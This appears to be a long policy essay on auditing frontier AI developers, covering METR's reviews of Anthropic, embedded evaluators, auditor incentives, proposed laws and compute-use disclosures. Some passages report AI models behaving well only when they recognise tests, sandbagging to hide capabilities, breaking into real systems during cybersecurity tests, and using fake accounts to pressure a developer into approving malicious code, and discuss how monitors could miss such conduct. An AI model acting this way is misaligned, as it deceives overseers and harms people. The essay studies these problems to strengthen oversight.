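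Thresholds can be hard to apply even when their wording doesn't change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models the company had on 15 July. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold has little value if the company and its reviewer can look at the same models and disagree about whether they have crossed it.

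### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several kinds of catastrophic risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examines whether Anthropic was right that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm because of misalignment. Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

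Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing) and that its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It also argues that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent most of the remaining misalignment from causing a catastrophe. If each claim is well supported independently of the others, one can be wrong without making the overall risk high.

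Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic later gave METR. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions. METR had less access than in the 2025 pilot, when it could ask the company for more evidence.

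METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

How long a low risk rating stays valid depends on why the risk was low. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, the ability to do the damage unnoticed and a failure of monitoring. With illustrative chances of 20 percent, 0.5 percent and 50 percent, the combined risk is 0.05 percent. If a later model is more capable and the chance that it could do the damage unnoticed rises to 25 percent, the combined risk rises fifty-fold to 2.5 percent, even though alignment and monitoring are no worse. METR's agreement about July therefore gives little reassurance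 about models much stronger than July's. In its June tests of Mythos 5, METR also could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Those tests covered software and research, not sabotage, so they don't contradict the later review, but they show how hard it can be to establish that a capability is absent.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of METR's review know to lower their estimate of the monitoring, though not by how much. Without the review, they would have had too favourable a picture and no way of knowing it. Giving an auditor confidential access was therefore useful, even though the access was modest and Anthropic held a veto.

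The review is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had not hidden an obvious disaster in its internal report, since METR published harsh criticism and would presumably have objected to anything worse. It is weak evidence that the models were aligned, because a "low" rating does little to distinguish low risk from higher risk if the methods might well have produced it in either case.

### Evaluators inside the company

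Amodei proposed much deeper access in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the company's training processes and its finished models. He called this the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable, and compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to providing this access without waiting for other companies to do the same.

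The arrangement began on 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company hardware and a place to work. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR can publish its conclusions, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

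By the end of November, METR had published two assessments based on extensive access to Anthropic's information. One was the 5 November review that questioned the early warning threshold. The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

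That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be useful to a competitor. But outsiders cannot check whether the redactions went further than necessary. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot tell whether a second expert would have drawn a different conclusion from the same material. One remedy would be to let another auditor see the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it agrees with METR.

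Gyges (2026) rejected the whole plan a month before it started, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The first objection concerns how auditors are chosen and paid, which the next section covers. The other two concern what embedded evaluators can find.

Amodei's comparison to banking makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank that refuses to cooperate with its supervisor can face legal penalties, whereas a developer that ends a voluntary arrangement mainly loses some goodwill. It would lose more if a contract guaranteed evaluators the right to announce that their access had been reduced. Six people cannot read everything a frontier developer produces, but they could choose what to examine without telling the company in advance. A developer with something to hide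 would then have to keep evidence of it out of all its records.

Employee-like access appears to be at least as deep as AAL-2 requires in Brundage and colleagues' scheme. It falls short of AAL-3, which requires several accredited auditors who have the authority to examine any area of concern and are paid by someone other than the company. It is still a large change from the review that METR published on 20 October, which was based on a single document and subject to a veto.

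### Changes after the audit

Developers often adjust their models, filters and instructions, so an audit can be out of date within days or weeks. If there were a 10 percent chance each week of a change that mattered to the auditor's conclusion, the chance of no such change in 12 weeks would be about 28 percent.

Safeguards can also fail by accident. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier (an automated filter) related to chemical and biological risks. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is. An auditor who tested the filter just before such a gap opened would have correctly reported that it worked. If audits were annual, the auditor might not have tested it again until the gap was almost a year old.

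Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically when a condition no longer holds. For example, a finding about a filter could lapse when the company changes the filter or connects the model to a new tool. Auditors would still examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, at intervals. They would also return after major releases or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. This seems clearly better than an annual report, provided the company cannot decide which changes the auditor hears about. Embedded evaluators would have a better chance of noticing a change that nobody reported.

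### Dependence on company records

Even an honest company may not know what is in its own records. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

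Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which would take one person about 15 years to read at one per second without a break. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude. That review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

METR's request for evidence exposed a mistake before METR had examined anything. But METR was relying on Anthropic to assemble the evidence, so if nobody had noticed the missing transcripts, METR might not have either. Auditors will also need AI to search records on this scale. If they use the developer's own model and it is misaligned, it might not reliably flag its own misconduct. Using a model from another company, or having people read a sample of the records, would provide some protection.

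Auditors can compare sources that different people control, such as logs, invoices and accounts from staff, and look for discrepancies. They can also ask how the developer searched its files and repeat the search on files they choose. Neither approach will reliably expose a developer that removed every mention of an incident from its files before the auditor arrived, so later sections cover technical records that are harder to alter.

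### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is probably being tested. A model with this ability may behave well only when it detects signs of a test, or may sandbag, which means deliberately scoring low to hide a capability. Even an honest company may therefore pass on misleading results to auditors.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2 percent of the real situations that give it an opportunity. If it behaves the same way in tests, the chance that 500 independent tests reveal nothing is about one in 24,000. If it recognises 90 percent of the tests and never does anything dangerous in those, its failure rate across all tests drops to 0.2 percent, and the chance that they reveal nothing rises to 37 percent. Running more tests would lower that chance, but not if the model recognised all of them.

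During a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. The two explanations are improved training and greater awareness of being tested. Good behaviour that comes from better training should carry over to real use, but it might not if the models merely recognised the test. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

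Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026) had also warned, in a review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's alignment assessment. Neither Anthropic nor METR treats test results that show no problems as proof, so auditors should state in their published opinions how far they rely on such results.

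Auditors can make tests more realistic, or vary the clues that a situation is artificial and see whether the model's behaviour changes. With access to the model's internals, they can look for signs that it has recognised a test, or try to draw out abilities it is hiding. Brundage and colleagues include such work at AAL-2. None of it is conclusive, because a model may rely on clues the auditors have not thought of.

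Evaluators with continuous access inside the company could also compare the model's test results with logs of its everyday use by staff, and a large difference would be a warning. However, ordinary work rarely gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so good behaviour there is weaker evidence about the situations that matter most. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as EconoTimes reports. Expertise may matter most for this problem, since an evaluator with unlimited access who trusts the test scores will make the same mistake as the company.

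## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors

A skilled auditor with good access may still have a reason to be lenient. In most current arrangements, the developer picks the auditor, negotiates the audit's scope, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. It can choose a firm known for mild reports and leave its riskiest system out of the audit. It can also offer the firm other paid work, such as designing the controls that the firm later examines. The auditor knows it may lose the client if its report is harsh.

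Suppose an audit earns the auditor a profit of $300,000 a year and clients usually stay for five years, so a client is worth $1.5 million. If an unfavourable opinion raises the chance of losing the client from 10 to 50 percent, it costs the auditor $600,000 on average. If the auditor instead gives a favourable opinion to a developer that broke its commitment, it loses money only if the truth comes out. With a 5 percent chance of exposure and a loss of $8 million, the average cost is $400,000, which is $200,000 less than the cost of the unfavourable opinion. Even an auditor that isn't corrupt may respond to this incentive by giving its client the benefit of the doubt whenever the evidence is unclear.

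The risk to an auditor's reputation is supposed to prevent this, but it did not stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, cites Andersen's subsequent collapse as an example of that risk. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect audit firms. It also made an independent committee of a listed company's directors, instead of its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. The White House accord includes a similar committee, but only to review the auditors' reports.

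### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that different incentives produce different audits comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the existing system. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made several changes at once:

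- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers measured a random sample of the same sources again, soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same period, and these firms also reported more truthfully where the plant did not choose or pay them. This suggests that the arrangement, rather than the honesty or skill of particular firms, explains the improvement.

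The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

The regulator learned almost nothing from the old audits. Out of every 100 plants, 41 complied and 93 passed. If all the compliant plants passed, a pass raised the chance that a plant complied from 41 percent to only 44 percent.

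### What carries over to AI

AI developers and their auditors have the same incentives as those plants and their auditors, although the results may not be as bad. METR is a nonprofit with a mission of its own, and it has published harsh criticism of a company that gave it access. Commercial firms that the accord's signatories hire by 31 December may depend more on pleasing their clients.

Auditors can check some claims about AI by repeating a measurement. If one auditor reports that a developer's monitors caught 19 of 20 planted connections, a second team can plant 20 more. This method can't check a judgement that misalignment poses a low risk.

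Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs many auditors. With six developers and perhaps three qualified firms, every auditor would expect to audit every developer again. A random draw might also send biosecurity specialists to examine chip logs. It would be better for an outside body to match auditors to developers by expertise, for a fixed term that the developer can neither shorten nor renew. With only six audits a year, re-checking a fifth of them would cover about one, so it would be better to repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit.

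Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish polluters, which is probably part of why emissions fell. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers alone can't change how companies behave. The measures she wants include requiring companies to fix the problems that testers find. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. A scheme that copies only one or two of them would probably bring less improvement.

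### The designs on offer

Six arrangements for auditing AI developers are in use or under discussion. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Design | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody named | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act, from the draft Great American AI Act | The developer; the largest must choose a licensed firm | The developer | The Commerce Department, for licensed firms | Bill in the House; not law |
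| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | No licensing scheme | Signed into law |
| Anthropic's framework | An assignment system | A pooled fund | A rating and licensing system | Proposal |
| Industry standards body | The body, if it follows the financial model | Its members | A government agency, on the same model | Under discussion |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The public | EU courts | Powers in force since 2 August |

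Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but the companies' December commitments don't require such a committee to approve the auditors.

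The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would create licensed auditors called independent verification organisations. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI, a federal centre for AI standards, would license them and that large developers would have to hire one for audits twice a year. In July the sponsors introduced a revised version of these provisions, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), under which a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the auditors instead.

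The bill requires two kinds of audit. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an outside party every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. That auditor needs no licence, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed auditor to report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate.

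Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the developer can replace a strict auditor the next year. The bill partly offsets this by penalising leniency. The Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if a model it verified lacks adequate safeguards, unless the auditor reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. A lenient auditor would then risk its whole business to keep one client. The Under Secretary can also order a further assessment to reproduce an auditor's findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. However, auditors may protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

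Under the bill, a developer has 14 days to describe its response to its auditor's advice, and the auditor then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. The bill doesn't directly force the developer to follow the advice, but later regulations would specify when corrective action is compulsory. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

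None of this is law. A September record on LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows only that the House referred the bill to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported the same month that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

States have moved faster. Illinois SB 315 requires yearly independent audits and sets rules on auditors' access and on publication, but these audits check only whether a company follows its own framework, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* points out. According to the Transparency Coalition, California has enacted SB 813, which calls for a state agency to convene working groups on audit standards, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering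 AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, which promotes licensed verification.

The FRONTIER Act could undo some of this work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the Act would bar states from imposing their own new audit duties on developers for catastrophic risks, and lists the Illinois law among its targets. This would be worthwhile if the federal system worked, because the largest developers would face a test of adequacy as well as compliance. But if Commerce licensed weak auditors, states could no longer make up for it.

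Anthropic's June framework comes closest to the Gujarat design. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company wants evaluators to be rated and assigned, so that developers can't shop for the most lenient one, and to have no financial ties to the developer. A fee is itself a financial tie, so that rule works best with the pooled funding that Fathom also finds in the framework. But Anthropic chose its current evaluators itself.

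OpenAI initially preferred that developers hire their own auditors and CAISI set the audit methods, according to Fathom. By September, OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, Rubio-Licht reports, citing Politico. The act would add licensing to the arrangement OpenAI first preferred, but developers would still choose their auditors.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that examines US brokers with its own staff. Brokers fund it, but they can't choose their examiner, and a federal agency oversees it. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can risk angering one of them. An AI body with six members would find that harder, especially if two threatened to leave.

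Under the EU's AI Act, the developer doesn't choose or pay the evaluators. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict the model's sale and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act provides for these evaluations when the developer's information is insufficient or when the Commission is investigating systemic risks, so they don't replace regular audits. The Commission also needs enough experts. Transformer notes that the Commission has appointed a 60-member scientific panel to support enforcement, and the panel can alert it to models that may need investigating.

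### What a published opinion should contain

The table below lists what outsiders need besides the auditor's conclusion and compares it with what the FRONTIER Act would require in a licensed auditor's report. The examples are invented.

| Item | Example | Required by the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "We examined both public models and one internal model, but no partner versions." | Yes |
| Access refused | "We asked for 14 sets of logs. The company refused three." | Yes, if the limit is material |
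| Tests run | "We planted 20 connections. The monitors caught 19." | Methods and material reviewed, but not every result |
| Redactions | "The company removed nine passages. Two of them support our main conclusion." | Their character and justification, but not who made them |
| Dissent | "One of our five reviewers considered the risk higher." | No |
| Fees and other ties | "We received $1.2 million for this audit and $300,000 for other work." | No; auditors would report their funding to the regulator |

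An auditor may ask for 14 sets of logs, be refused three, and find nothing wrong in the other 11. But the company chose which three to withhold, and if the auditor's opinion mentions only the 11, readers will probably assume the auditor wanted no others.

The opinion should give the auditor's fee, and the fee as a share of the auditor's revenue, so that readers can judge how much the auditor had to lose. A $1.2 million contract matters little to a large consultancy but could be most of a small evaluator's income. The opinion should also disclose whether the auditor helped design the controls, which Desai gives as an example of a relationship that should make readers question the auditor's objectivity.

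Dissent is useful because many findings about AI safety depend on judgement. Five reviewers may reach the same official conclusion unanimously or by three votes to two, but readers should trust the two results differently. Publishing disagreements could discourage frank discussion within the team, though the auditor could reduce this problem by leaving out names.

The developer shouldn't control how the public learns the result. Under the bill, the licensed auditor sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to hide a bad report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who join the scheme, can challenge redactions that seem too broad, and the Under Secretary must review them within 30 days. This is a good safeguard, but the auditor should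 write the public summary, because a developer could write an accurate one that opens with the tests it passed and leaves the logs it refused to hand over until the end.

### The case against mandatory licensing

The most practical objection is that too few people can do the work. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand models and possible attacks, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and neither skill alone qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. Strict licensing could exclude small specialist groups and leave the market to large firms that are good at paperwork. The bill addresses this by letting a licensed auditor subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the result, which should help but doesn't increase the number of experts. Many of the best candidates have worked for a developer or may want to, and developers can pay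 them more. A ban on moving directly between developers and auditors would make auditors more independent but even scarcer.

Licensing would also take time. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and the largest developers would have to hire an auditor within a year of the first suitable licence. If that licence took three months to issue and the first report took another six, the report could arrive about 27 months after the bill became law, when the models would be several generations newer. The 180 days and the year are maximums, however, and auditors hired under the accord could begin now and apply for licences later. Congress could also allow provisional licences for organisations that have already audited a frontier developer. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence if new technology makes the auditor's methods obsolete.

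The risk of capture is harder to address. An official who grants and revokes licences could favour auditors who are lenient with well-connected companies, or threaten those who aren't. The government may also have its own interest in the audit results. Transformer reported in June that senior officials had discussed taking government stakes in major AI companies, whose auditors the government would license. The bill's main safeguard is a yearly report on auditors' independence by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The report could expose capture, but it couldn't reverse a licensing decision.

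The bill also protects licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, which removes another source of discipline. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few firms might take the work, because damages from one catastrophe could exceed everything they own. But with it, the main risk for a careless auditor is losing its licence, so it matters more that the licensing official is independent.

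These objections show that licensing can fail, but letting developers choose their auditors has the same problem more directly, because the company being audited controls the auditor's income. Licensing alone doesn't fix this, since a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed firm. Independent assignment and pooled payment matter more, and neither requires a new law. The accord's six signatories could pay into a common fund now and let an outside panel assign auditors for fixed terms. But they would be giving up control voluntarily, so any of them could take it back after a bad report.

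### Auditors across borders

An auditor may be independent of a developer but not of the developer's government. This would matter if the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, because each would have to believe that the other's companies were complying.

A licence under the FRONTIER Act would probably not satisfy China. The bill requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry, but not of the US government, which could revoke their licences. It also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and allows companies to redact public reports for national security. China would particularly want to know about any military or intelligence use of American models. Transformer relayed reports in June that the National Security Agency was using an Anthropic model for offensive cyber operations, possibly with the help of Anthropic staff. The accord's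 timetable has a similar problem because, as Stan notes, the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that agreed it. The US government would have just as much reason to doubt an auditor licensed in Beijing.

Even friendly governments sometimes stop trusting each other's safety approvals. Amodei wants AI models to pass inspections like those for aircraft, and aviation authorities have long relied on one another's approvals. The US authority had let Boeing's own employees do some of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes, China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, two days before the United States did, and the European authority conducted its own review before letting it fly again. The EU could likewise decline to rely on American AI audits, since the AI Act doesn't oblige the Commission to accept a foreign auditor's conclusion.

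Countries could instead use joint teams. The IAEA sends inspectors of many nationalities, and a state can object to particular individuals. Under an AI agreement, each side could name some of the auditors, and both could sign the findings. Elon Musk has suggested that American companies and three or four leading Chinese ones test one another's models before release, as Rubio-Licht reports. Rivals have little reason to be lenient, but they have reasons to exaggerate faults and learn trade secrets. Each government would also worry about letting the other's experts near its best models. Joint teams may therefore have to rely on evidence that both sides can test without seeing the models.

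## Disclosing how computing power is used

A developer could account for how it used its chips last month, and both sides could test that evidence without seeing any models. The account might show that a fifth of the chips were used to improve AI, without revealing how. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed on 10 November that frontier companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support.

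The auditors would have to establish that the compute they can see is doing what the company declared, and that no significant compute is out of their view. These are tests of correctness and completeness in Baker and colleagues' sense. Dean and Larsen published a detailed procedure a week after Lifland's proposal. Their invented example shows a company's disclosures before and after it slows its research:

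| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer traffic reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research means work that makes AI models more able, such as experiments with algorithms, preparing data, and training.

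### Limits that never mention compute

Lifland argues that nearly every way of slowing AI development, short of switching the chips off, depends on an accounting of how computing power is used. Without one, a developer could break a rule on chips that nobody monitors, or on monitored chips under a false description. A cap on research compute requires this accounting, and so does a rule that a company may not use a new model in its own research for three months, because the auditor has to know that no chip in the company is running that model for research. The auditor must also make sure that staff aren't using the model through the public service, or using a rival's newer model instead.

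The same reasoning covers both unconditional pacing, which applies a fixed limit whatever happens, and conditional pacing, which applies one only when some test is met. A 10 percent cap on research compute throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research would be unconditional. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed a conditional version in August. If automated research passed a threshold of severe risk, policy would encourage companies to shift resources to other work, such as running existing models and building applications. Unlike a fixed cap, a conditional rule requires measuring capability or risk, but once the condition is met, the company still has to prove that it slowed down. The accounting should start before then, because a baseline would be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

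Hidden chips hardly matter for rules on release, since a model that the public can't reach doesn't break them. If no model may reach the public before it passes agreed tests, an auditor can compare the fingerprint of the model on the public service with that of the tested one. But such a rule is easy to check partly because it covers so little. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that American and European rules in 2025 concentrated on systems for outside users, although companies can also use their most capable models internally, for example to automate research.

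Auditors can also check some rules on safeguards without the accounting, such as a requirement to have an incident hotline. A rule that software must monitor every AI agent inside the company is much harder to check, because the accounting can limit how many unmonitored agents there could be but can't show that there are none. If one copy of a model runs on 16 chips, a developer with a million chips could hide 1,000 of them and run about 60 unmonitored copies, and accounting that covered the other 99.9 percent of the chips would miss them all.

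Lifland's better argument is that a regulator might forbid a company to train large models until it has safeguards, and that somebody would then have to check that none of its data centres was training one.

### What large training runs leave out

Auditors could miss most of a company's research compute if they saved work by watching only for large training runs, which are what current laws count. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of research compute spending that went to final runs, meaning those that produced released models. For OpenAI in 2024, the final runs cost about $500 million out of $5 billion, or 9.6 percent. The share was 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic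 data (training material that AI models write) and models that the companies never released.

These rough estimates for three companies measure spending rather than arithmetic operations. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending. Some of the rest of the spending may also have paid for large runs that an auditor would notice. Even so, a rule that applied only to final runs would not have covered between 77 and 90 percent of these companies' research spending.

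Lifland warns that delaying only the training runs would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and progress would jump when the company could train again and used them all at once. In the meantime, China or another rival might steal the methods. Slowing the discovery of new methods means limiting experiments, most of which are probably too small to reach a legal threshold and matter only in total.

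### From chip inventory to published report

The accounting begins with a list of every chip the developer owns or rents, with its location and the dates the developer had use of it. Different chips have to be converted into one unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which is based on a common Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Users* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, compares how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second at its peak. By this measure, a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Peak speed is an imperfect guide to useful work, so a developer could give its researchers the chips that perform better than their rating. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

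The list has to record who uses the chips as well as who owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed this year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If companies declared only the chips they own, Anthropic's declaration would leave these out. If both companies declare the rental, an auditor can compare the two entries.

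About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommendation systems. If the inventory covered only DeepMind, Google could keep a research project out of it by moving the project to another division. It would be safer to cover the whole company and report the other divisions' use as a separate category.

The auditor then compares the inventory with records that other people keep.

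| Record | Who keeps it | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and delivery notes | Chip sellers | Purchased chips missing from the inventory | Chips bought through another company |
| Cloud bills and usage records | Cloud companies | Rented chips missing from the inventory | Rentals by a contractor or affiliate |
| Electricity records | Utilities and data-centre operators | More activity at a site than the developer declared | Small groups of chips, unknown sites |
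| Job logs | The developer | Chip-hours with no recorded job | Jobs with false descriptions |

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI shows how two such records can support each other. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reached a broadly similar figure from media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. An auditor would need invoices and meter readings to be more precise. The estimate leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add about 25 percent. OpenAI doesn't control those chips, but an agreement should specify whether they count.

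Cloud companies can help auditors check what computing power is used for, as well as how much is used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) explains that these companies already have most of the non-confidential information needed to tell how much compute a customer's job uses and whether it is large-scale training or inference. But some cloud companies have invested billions in the developers they serve, so an auditor shouldn't treat their records as fully independent.

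The developer also logs every job. Dean and Larsen's log records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also records the code, the datasets and any AI agent that started the job. For inference, it also records the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of that text later feeds into training. Software and staff then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Later sections cover ways to check what a job was without trusting its label.

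The company must also estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines, broken ones and new equipment that isn't running yet. In the sample disclosure, the idle share is 7 percent. A developer with a million chips could therefore disclose all of them and still run a secret project on 50,000 by declaring those idle.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. It would include the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 of the projects the company had classed as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute really went to capabilities work, 30 draws would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. But if readers recognised such a project from its description only 30 percent of the time, the chance of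 exposing at least one would fall to 60 percent. Having the auditor make the draw and letting it inspect the code behind each description would help.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders could verify the amount and allocation of compute today or in the near future. Dean and Larsen, however, think the basic version of their scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They believe that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even during a slowdown.

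### What 50,000 missing chips could do

An error of that size could matter a great deal. Take a developer that uses one million H100-equivalents, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and an auditor who can't account for 5 percent of them. If each of the 50,000 missing chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then in 30 days (2.592 million seconds) they perform

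50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

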